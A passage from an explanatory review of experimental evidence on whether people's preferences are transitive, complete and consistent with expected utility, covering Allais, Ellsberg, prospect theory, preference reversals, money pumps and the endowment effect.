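Only one of Tversky's eight students significantly violated this condition. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's lotteries, a set with equal average winnings, a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals, and distractors. Of the 54 tests (18 students on three sets), two showed a significant violation, both by the same student. That is fewer than false alarms alone would produce on average. In simulations, the test rejected about 77 per cent of randomly chosen patterns that broke the condition, so it was strong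 enough to detect violations.

This is good evidence that cycles are less common than many psychologists thought, but passing the test doesn't show that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option one time in three, would make choices with exactly the same frequencies as the supervisor's.

The defence also partly concedes that people are not coherent agents, because a coherent agent has one fixed utility function and someone whose ranking changes from minute to minute does not. The supervisor's choices can vary under a fixed utility function, since the walk to the library really is longer on some days. But if a student changes her choice between the same two lotteries in the same room, her choices fit a fixed utility function only if she values the lotteries equally.

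Researchers have counted anywhere from one to six intransitive people among Tversky's eight students, depending on the statistical test they used. Ranyard and colleagues report that in 2014 Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods, which compare how well rival hypotheses predict the data. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the students, and against Regenwetter's condition for three. Researchers also disagree about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. Ranyard and colleagues cite five studies that found it again, while *Risky decision making* cites three that did not.

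### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the time people take to choose to try to tell whether cycles come from mistakes or from real preferences. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally, which is also when they make more mistakes. So if a cycle is due to mistakes, at least some of the choices in it should be slow.

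The exact rule extends one from Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*. Let p(x) be how often a person chooses x over y, and let Fₓ(t) be the share of those choices that she makes within t seconds. Her choices reveal a preference for x if

p(x)·Fₓ(t) ≥ p(y)·Fᵧ(t) for every t.

She has chosen x at least as often as y by any deadline we set. This holds whatever form the random part of her choices takes, as long as closer decisions take her longer.

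One participant chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials. He chose the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent of trials, yet he chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 per cent of trials. His response times confirmed all three preferences, so this cycle of preferences counts as genuine. Another participant also had a majority cycle, but her response times left one of the three preferences in doubt, so her result was inconclusive.

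Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the rule to two existing datasets, one with 60 people making 960 choices each and one with 30 people making 200 each. They considered only sets of lotteries where response times settled every preference needed to check for a loop. On average, 19 per cent of these sets in the larger dataset and 14 per cent in the smaller one showed genuine violations of transitivity. The share for individuals ranged from zero to half. In a typical violation, people repeatedly gave up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then reversed all these trades by accepting a much lower chance of a much larger prize. These loops run in the opposite direction to the ones Tversky predicted.

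Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that some preferences are intransitive. It is the strongest evidence so far, but some of the cycles could still be due to chance. The rule applies to exact probabilities, and the data contain at most 48 answers to each question. The percentages also can't be applied to ordinary life, because the original experimenters chose their lotteries to study intransitivity.

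The layout of the screen also affects the result. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found violations of transitivity using the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People's choices were much more transitive when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's explanation, which predicts cycles when people compare prizes with prizes and chances with chances. It also means that the transitivity of a person's choices depends partly on how her options are presented.

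### Options that people cannot rank

Completeness fails more clearly than transitivity. Nearly all the experiments above made people choose one of two options every time, and Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a forced choice makes the data look complete whether or not the person has a preference. Luce and Raiffa suspected in 1957 that many cycles arise because people must choose between things they cannot compare.

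To detect a preferential gap between two options, an experimenter has to rule out that the person values them exactly equally, since a small improvement to either one would then make the person prefer it. Experimenters look for people who pay to let chance decide, put off the decision, or keep what they already have despite a slightly better offer.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times in a row and told them in advance that the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers to some questions, and forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Some people also paid for a coin flip between the two options. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility, which implies that a coin flip between two options is never better than the better option. But it doesn't prove that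 people's preferences are incomplete, since someone with complete preferences might like to hedge.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) comes closer to testing for a gap in people's preferences. Participants chose between a bet with unknown odds and a bet with known odds, which varied from question to question, or let a random device choose for them. A person with complete preferences under expected utility should be indifferent between the bets at no more than one value of the known odds, yet many participants let the device choose at several.

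In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two gambles, and paid them based on preferences estimated from their other rankings. About 40 per cent of people left at least one pair unranked, but they didn't do so often. Vague beliefs don't seem to be the main reason, because people left about as many pairs unranked when they knew the odds. When people had to choose, they made more inconsistent choices and more reversals, as Luce and Raiffa would have expected.

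In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) let 308 people in Britain and Germany defer decisions at a small expected cost. Participants saw each of 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times, without feedback. They seldom deferred, and mostly did so when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly better. Even a small cost will lead some people to pick something without a real preference, so the number of deferrals probably understates how often people lacked one. But some people may have deferred because they were tired.

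People became more consistent with practice. In the last round, 57.5 per cent of people made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter were consistent across all 75 decisions, if we allow for indifference between some lotteries. So some of the inconsistency in one-off experiments comes from unfamiliar questions, and people can remove it by thinking about the same options again. But even in the last round, more than 40 per cent made choices that did not fit a single strict ranking.

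### The endowment effect

People's tendency to keep what they have is much stronger than their tendency to put off choices. In an experiment published in 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had received. Students who were allowed to choose between the two split almost evenly, so many of the others took home an item only because they happened to be given it.

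People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which is called the endowment effect. In one experiment in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), the median owner of a mug wanted $7.12 to sell it, while the median buyer would pay $2.87. A third group, who could choose between receiving a mug and receiving money, switched to the money at only $3.12. This group and the sellers would both end up with either a mug or money, so the sellers' high price wasn't due to their being one mug richer than the buyers.

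Horowitz and McConnell's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (2002) covered 45 studies and found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices, though only about three times for ordinary private goods. A few very large ratios can dominate an average like this. Tunçel and Hammitt's *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (2014) used the geometric mean, which extreme values affect less, and found a ratio of about 3.3 across 76 studies. It also found a much smaller gap for ordinary goods than for things people rarely buy, such as environmental improvements. The gap also depends partly on procedure. Plott and Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap for mugs disappeared when they trained people thoroughly and kept their answers anonymous.

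The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An owner sees selling the mug as a loss, and a buyer sees getting it as a gain. If that is right, a person can rank every pair of options at any moment, so her preferences are complete. But her ranking changes when her possessions change, so no fixed utility function over mugs and money describes her.

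The economist Truman Bewley suggested a different explanation in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). He assumed that people whose beliefs are too vague to give exact probabilities leave the status quo only for something that is better under every probability they consider possible. The same idea applies to vague tastes. Suppose someone's preferences are incomplete, so that she can't rank a mug against any sum between $3 and $7. Without any change in those preferences, she will sell the mug only for more than $7 if she owns it, and buy it only for less than $3 if she doesn't.

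Offering her a slightly better swap can't tell us which explanation is right, because both predict that she will turn it down. The people who chose between a mug and money set prices close to the buyers' prices, which gives some support to loss aversion. A simple preferential gap gives no obvious reason for them to settle so near the bottom of the range. But Chapman, Dean and colleagues found evidence against loss aversion in *Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017), a survey of about 3,000 American adults. The people with the largest gaps between buying and selling prices for lottery tickets were not the most loss-averse on separate measures. So the endowment effect is strong evidence against a fixed, complete ranking of goods, but it doesn't show on its own that completeness is the part that fails.

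If Bewley's explanation is right, the owner's choices are less foolish than they look. Michael Mandler argued in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) that people with incomplete preferences can make choices that look intransitive without ending up worse off. Like John and David with their pizza, someone who gives up what she has only for something she ranks higher can't be money-pumped, as long as her rankings contain no cycles.

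## Do people follow expected utility when outcomes are uncertain?

A person can rank every option consistently and still break the rules of expected utility, which also govern how she must weigh outcomes by their chances. In 1953 Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that leads many people to do this. Someone first chooses between A and B, then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
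- C: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. In the first choice, they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have a million for certain. In the second, 10 and 11 per cent feel about the same, so they go for the bigger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

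u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides gives

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) gives

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1),

which is the opposite. Being very cautious doesn't help, because the contradiction holds whatever the three numbers are.

Leonard Savage made the problem easier to see by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

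| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the remaining tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under the independence axiom, tickets that pay the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice, so people who choose A and D violate the axiom.

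### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem that, unlike Allais's, leaves some of the odds unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes out than if a black one does. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

Only two outcomes are possible, $100 or nothing, so the better bet is simply the likelier one. Preferring red to black implies that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that

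P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and therefore that P(black) > P(red). No set of probabilities satisfies both. People seem to avoid bets with unknown odds, and they know the exact odds of red (30 in 90) and of "black or yellow" (60 in 90).

Someone with these preferences is open to a Dutch book if she buys and sells each bet at a single price. But she may think that the chance of black, like that of yellow, could be anything from 25 to 42 per cent, and base her buying price on the lower figure and her selling price on the higher one. Then nobody can make a sure profit from her, just as nobody could from the dealer in rain tickets.

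### The common ratio effect and prospect theory

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a simpler variant of Allais's problem. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. They then divided both chances by four, so the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. This time 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000.

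If we set u(0) at zero, the usual answer to the first question, choosing a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, implies u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by a quarter gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.20·u(4,000), so the same person should prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Switching to the riskier option when both chances shrink in proportion is called the common ratio effect.

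Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the switch by supposing that people don't take probabilities at face value. It values a chance p of gaining x at w(p)·v(x), where v measures gains and losses from where the person stands now, and w is a weight. A common formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, every probability gets its true weight and, for gains, the theory reduces to expected utility. If γ is somewhat lower, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) simulates a chooser with γ = 0.7 and v(x) = x^0.8. This chooser gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.17 and a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.78.

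She makes both of Kahneman and Tversky's majority choices. If she values 3,000 at 1, she values 4,000 at about 1.26. She gives an 80 per cent chance a weight of 0.68, so that chance of 4,000 is worth about 0.85 to her (0.68 × 1.26), and she takes the certain 3,000. When the probabilities are cut to a quarter, the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth about 0.32 (0.26 × 1.26) and the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29, so she switches. Going from certainty to 80 per cent and going from 25 to 20 per cent both cut the probability by a fifth, but the first lowers her weight by about a third and the second by only about an eighth.

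The 1992 version of the theory, which also covers gambles with several prizes, explains Allais's choices in a similar way. With the same γ, raising a chance from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.05 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.01. Someone with these weights chooses A and D if she values $5 million between about 6 and 31 per cent more than $1 million. Under expected utility, her answers to both of Allais's questions depend on whether she values $5 million more than 1.1 times as much as $1 million, so she cannot prefer both A and D.

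### How common are these choices?

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern of answers in 94 per cent of the items, though often in a weaker form. But repeating the same questions can't show what people would choose with other amounts and odds.

The results depend heavily on the questions asked. In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 Allais experiments and called the paradox fragile. It appeared mostly when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and when the experimenter described the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities. Their companion review, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found the effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 43, and the reverse effect in 15. An experimenter who knows this literature could probably design a study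 to get any of the three results.

### Could noise produce the effect?

People often give different answers to the same question, and this randomness can create a common ratio effect even among people whose true preferences fit expected utility. Suppose one such person slightly prefers the certain 3,000. Cutting both chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. If her feelings about each option fluctuate as much as before, her second choice will be closer to 50-50. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, someone who takes the safer option 80 per cent of the time in the first question would take it about 58 per cent of the time in the second. She would switch from safe to risky about a third of the time, and from risky to safe about 12 per cent of the time.

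Noise of this kind can't make one person choose their less preferred option more than half the time, but it can reverse the majority choice in a group. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two-thirds of a group always take the certain prize in the first question and choose at random in the second, while the other third take the risky option both times. The share choosing the safer option falls from two-thirds in the first question to one-third in the second, although nobody's underlying preferences violate expected utility.

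McGranaghan and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. They asked people what certain amount would be as good as an 80 per cent chance of $30, and what amount, received with a 20 per cent chance, would be as good as a 16 per cent chance of $30. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal, because the second question only divides both chances by five. Someone with a real common ratio preference gives a higher amount in the second question. Random errors make both answers less precise, but if the errors average zero dollars, they don't change the average difference between the answers.

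McGranaghan and colleagues tested 900 people on 15 combinations of probabilities. Prospect theory, fitted to people's answers to the first kind of question, predicted that the second answer would be between about $3 and $9 higher. The average second answer was lower in 12 of the 15 combinations and never more than about $1 higher. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

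At one combination, significantly more people leaned the classic way than the reverse, by 140 to 104. It used an 80 per cent chance and then a fifth of that chance, very close to what Kahneman and Tversky used. When people instead named the prize that would make the gamble as good as a fixed amount, the split there widened to 174 against 79. Kahneman and Tversky therefore seem to have found a real preference, but in an unusual part of the range.

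The same participants also made ordinary choices, and here the amounts on offer mattered a great deal. One group chose between $22 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $30, and then between a 20 per cent chance of $22 and an 18 per cent chance of $30. In this group, 37 per cent switched in the classic direction and 9 per cent in the reverse, although the group's average valuations differed slightly in the reverse direction. In another group, which chose between $4 for certain and a 20 per cent chance of $30, 8 per cent switched in the classic direction and 28 per cent in the reverse.

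Noise fits the second result well. Most people in that group valued the gamble at more than $4, and noise then makes them choose the safer option more often when the chances of winning shrink. But noise doesn't fit the results for the choice between $12 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30. People valued that gamble at about $20 on average, so noise should again have favoured the reverse pattern, yet 23 per cent showed the classic pattern and only 4 per cent the reverse. Certainty seems to appeal to people in direct choices in a way that the prices they name don't reflect.

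Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute the whole approach, arguing that the result depends on which kind of randomness we assume. If a person's utility function changes from one choice to the next but she always follows it, she is equally likely to choose the safer option in both questions, so noise can't create the effect. McGranaghan and colleagues' argument works only if there are random errors in the value of each whole lottery. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find this an odd model of expected utility, because the person's preferences then violate expected utility every time she chooses, and she sometimes picks a lottery that is plainly worse.

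They also prove that if errors can be any size, people who follow expected utility could produce almost any pair of average valuations. That weakens the valuation test in general, but it weakens this particular result less. McGranaghan and colleagues had already worked out that, for a risk-averse person with the usual kind of noise, the bias would make a common ratio preference appear where there was none, so it can't easily explain why they failed to find one.

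Echenique and Tserenjigmid would instead count a violation when more than half of people choose the safer option in one question and fewer than half do in the other. By this test, 41 per cent of the 143 earlier designs show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice experiments, each occurs 10 per cent of the time. In 10,000 simulated experiments with someone who follows prospect theory, the test correctly rejected expected utility 9,727 times, while a test that allowed for every possible mixture of people and errors rejected it three times. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid's test would also reject expected utility for the imaginary group above, in which everyone follows it apart from random slips.

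So the common ratio effect is real in direct choices with particular amounts, but probability weighting, the standard explanation, is a poor guide to how people value gambles more generally. Later work makes that explanation look even weaker. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Allais's original problem and found patterns that no leading theory explains. According to Caltech's summary of an earlier version, people had small common ratio preferences, but on Allais's problem they systematically leaned the opposite way from what he predicted.

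### Preferences or mistakes?

Savage himself first chose A and D. After thinking of the tickets, he changed his second answer to C and wrote, "I have corrected an error". Allais saw no error, and thought a sensible person could have good reason to care about certainty.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested the idea that such choices are mistakes by removing the risk. He showed people 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, it opened all the boxes and paid the average, so this set was worth exactly $22.50 and nobody had a good reason to value it at anything else.

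Oprea looked for the pattern that prospect theory is best known for predicting. The research blog Data Colada gives the example of people who pay more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of $100, and also pay more than $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. With large probabilities both tendencies reverse, so people undervalue likely gains and gamble to escape likely losses. Oprea's 184 online participants did all of this with the lotteries. With the mirrors, the pattern was 97 per cent as strong and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who misvalued the lotteries most also tended to misvalue the mirrors most, with a correlation of 0.68. If the pattern comes from feelings about risk, people should show it with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14 per cent did.

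Oprea concludes that people find it hard to combine many pieces into one value, and fall back on rough guesses. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. But in a version with students, more training and five times the pay, the main pattern was weaker overall, and only 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong in mirrors. This suggests at least part of the behaviour is a response to risk.

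Some participants may have misunderstood the task. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75 per cent of people who got comprehension questions wrong. Those people also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Confusion alone can produce the same pattern as probability weighting. Someone who picks random values between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is far too high for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and far too low for a 90 per cent chance.

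This is a serious objection to Oprea's claim that complexity explains most of the pattern. It does less to defend the older experiments, because many of them used similar tasks and didn't check whether people could value something with no risk. Even if Oprea is right, prospect theory could still predict what people do with lotteries, since his participants followed the pattern there too, but it would be describing their mistakes instead of their tastes.

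Researchers can also ask people which rules they want to follow. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six axioms to 110 people, mostly students, and let them decide whether each axiom should determine a choice for them, with real money at stake. 83 per cent accepted independence. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, which only about one in ten accepted.

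The participants then chose among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to elicit violations of the axioms. Three-quarters of the people who had endorsed independence violated it at least once. When shown a conflict, participants could change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, or leave both unchanged.

| Axiom | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
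| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never choose a plainly worse lottery | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all six axioms, people sided with the axiom far more often than they abandoned it, as Savage did. The evidence is weaker for independence, the axiom that Allais's choices violate, because people corrected only a third of those violations. Many of those who left their violations uncorrected were probably tired or didn't follow the explanation, rather than disagreeing with the axiom after careful thought. People were just as reluctant to correct choices of plainly worse lotteries, which hardly anyone would defend. The high rate of these plainly bad choices is also evidence for the kind of noise that Echenique and Tserenjigmid find odd.

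A change of mind isn't always a sign of better thinking either. In an online follow-up, people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to bring their choices into line with independence. Some may have been deferring to a rule they had already accepted. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of detecting mistakes in risky choices: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking, as Oprea did, whether the same behaviour appears where it is clearly wrong. The three methods gave conflicting results about which choices were mistakes.

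### Who counts as incoherent?

If people who choose A and D actually prefer them and aren't making a mistake, they are not coherent agents, and thinking harder won't change that. Their preferences may still be complete and transitive. For example, someone who follows prospect theory from a fixed starting point gives every lottery a number and picks the highest, so her preferences meet both conditions even though those numbers aren't expected utilities.

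If the choices are mistakes, a utility function may describe what a person would choose after reflection, but not what she chooses now. A financial adviser could reasonably use it to help her, but an economist who used it to predict her behaviour would often be wrong. If the choices are mostly noise, the economist could keep expected utility as a model of her typical choice and add a random error. Different explanations can hold for different people, or for the same person on different questions, and the experiments don't yet reliably show how common each one is.

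The difference matters when people trade. Under expected utility, two risk-averse people who agree on the odds have no reason to bet with each other. *Betting under Common Beliefs* (Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) proves that if one of them weights probabilities, a bet can leave both better off by their own preferences. If the weighting is a taste, stopping the bet would hurt them both. The paper treats the weighting as an error and works out when it would be worth paying to teach that person statistics.

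## Do incoherent people lose money, and does competition correct them?

The standard arguments use imaginary money pumps, but some theorists think real ones exist in markets. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that people don't start out as expected-utility maximisers but pick up habits that make them look coherent, because other traders take money from anyone whose prices are inconsistent. They write that "Bayesians are made, not born", where a Bayesian is someone who acts on consistent probabilities. If they are right, incoherent people should lose money outside the laboratory, and they should become more coherent as they trade.

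### Preference reversals

Much of the evidence comes from pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. The "P bet" offers a high probability of a small win, and the "$ bet" offers a low probability of a large win. For example, the P bet could be a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 3, and the $ bet a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 chips and a 9 in 12 chance of losing 21. Both gain 7 chips on average. Many people would rather play the P bet, yet put a higher price on the $ bet. This is called a preference reversal, because they rank the P bet first when they choose between the bets and second when they price them.

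The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, suggested that preferences reverse because people who price a bet start from the amount they could win, then lower it too little to account for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

Students playing for tiny stakes may have little reason to think hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, therefore repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and people played with their own money. Forty-four people, including seven casino dealers, finished at least one game, which took one to four hours. The stakes were still modest. Nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75.

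Players first chose between bets and later named a selling price for each one. A roulette wheel then generated a random offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, the player sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, the player had to play the bet. Under this rule, players can lose but never gain by misstating what a bet is worth to them.

When players chose the P bet from a favourable pair, they later priced the $ bet higher 81 per cent of the time, but when they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 10 per cent of the time. Random errors are unlikely to produce such a large difference. When the bets lost money on average, players also reversed their preferences, but in the other direction, choosing the $ bet and then pricing it lower. So they weren't just asking high prices to keep playing, since that would have raised their prices for the unfavourable $ bets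 too.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' suspicion of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. The effect persisted and was no weaker when participants played for real money.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in *The causes of preference reversal* that people reverse their preferences mainly because they overprice long shots. Although the reversals look like circular preferences, violations of transitivity could not adequately explain them. Someone who reverses may therefore rank bets consistently when she chooses between them, and consistently but in a different order when she names prices, so that no single utility function describes both rankings.

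### Money pumps on real people

Lichtenstein talked a student through a money pump in an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed. The student priced a long shot at 550 points and a near-certain win of 400 points at 400, but always chose the near-certain win over the long shot. Lichtenstein proposed that he buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the near-certain win, and sell that back to her for 401. He would lose 149 points each round.

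He noticed that he was losing money before she had finished, but he was reluctant to change any of his answers. He could have stopped the losses by lowering his price for the long shot to 399 points, but he thought it was worth more and said he would be doing so "just to make myself look rational". He also still preferred to play the safer bet. The pump worked only because he agreed to buy the long shot at his own selling price, which is unusual because of the endowment effect.

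Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, took real money from people whose choices and prices conflicted, by making them carry out trades of this kind. The number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups that went through at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit.

Later experiments found much the same. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, describes one in which reversals fell from a third of answers to under 5 per cent after nine rounds. But it also describes a 1985 experiment in which the trades cut the average cost of a reversal by 39 per cent without making reversals less common.

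The lesson can carry over to new questions. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that people who had lost money in this way made fewer reversals in later, hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mostly because they lowered their prices for long shots. In another experiment, people learned from hypothetical examples of money pumps without losing anything.

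This is good evidence that people can correct a reversal once they see what it costs. However, the experimenters made the loss obvious within minutes, and in Chu and Chu's design people could not refuse the trades. Loomes and colleagues think that outside the laboratory, transparent money pumps are rare except in confidence tricks. People protect themselves from such tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, which don't require coherent preferences.

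### Does ordinary trading teach coherence?

Many mistakes in an ordinary market cost nothing. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to a shopper, but she mistakenly bids $8 in an auction where every winner pays the same market price. If the price is $6, she overpays by $1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $3, she still gets a bargain, and if it is $9, she buys nothing, so in both cases her mistake costs her nothing and gives her no reason to change.

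Loomes and colleagues argue that if traders learn from their mistakes because those mistakes cost them money, the learning should occur mainly among traders whose bids are close to the market price. These traders also determine the price, so an anomaly could disappear from prices while persisting in many traders' behaviour.

Researchers tested whether repeated trading removes anomalies, using experimental markets without money pumps. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as people gained experience, but preference reversals did not become less common. So repeated trading doesn't reliably remove anomalies, even among the traders who set the price.

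Even when an anomaly fades, people may not have discovered what they really want. Loomes and colleagues describe a "shaping effect", in which people move their bids towards the last market price, although that price carries no information about what the item is worth to them. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the price is usually above the typical bid, so buyers who follow it bid more. When people compete to sell, the price is usually below what the typical seller asks, so sellers who follow it ask for less. The gap between buying and selling prices then narrows because both groups are following the market price. An earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether found that reversals declined over five repeated auctions, but its participants were also following previous prices.

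The economist John List studied people with much more practice, the dealers and collectors who trade cards and other souvenirs at American sportscard shows. In a 2003 study, he ran a version of Knetsch's swap experiment with two collectibles of similar value. Nearly half of the dealers swapped, about as many as we would expect if ownership made no difference, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did. Visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers. List reported in 2004 that experienced traders also showed little or no endowment effect for mugs and chocolate bars, which they didn't normally trade, so they had learned more than sportscard prices.

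People who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, in which case trading didn't change them. List addressed this in a 2011 follow-up by giving randomly chosen people extra trading experience, which weakened their endowment effect. But dealers may treat anything they receive as stock to sell, and loss aversion was never supposed to apply to goods held for sale. Their willingness to swap a mug is therefore weak evidence of how they would value a house they live in.

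Other anomalies also persist among experienced traders. In 2002 List found that professional sportscard dealers could value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some worse cards added. This is a dominated valuation, since nobody is worse off for owning extra cards.

Overall, experience still seems to make people more coherent. In field experiments with more than 800 people, List and Millimet, in *The Market*, found that market experience made people's preferences more consistent. An experienced trader is probably more coherent than a novice about the things she trades, but she may not be coherent about everything.

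### Is incoherence expensive?

The best evidence that incoherent people end up poorer comes from the Dutch panel in which Choi and colleagues measured how close each person came to passing GARP. People whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and family structure. The result changed little with added controls for past income, risk tolerance and a personality test.

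This difference is large, but inconsistency may not have caused it. People who think carefully about 25 questions on a screen may also think carefully about pensions and loans. If so, the test would identify people who manage money well, even if violating GARP never lost anyone money.

Arkes and colleagues looked for direct evidence that incoherence harms people and found very little. They searched 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice and found no case of a person being continually exploited. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four measured what the inconsistency cost, and in all four, trading against people reduced either their reversals or their losses. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one offered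 new evidence worth a closer look.

Some evidence suggests that incoherent choices can leave an agent better off. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average, even after allowing for their attitudes to risk. They also describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when it might starve or meet a predator. At some levels of energy reserves, the choices that gave the animal the best chance of survival were circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

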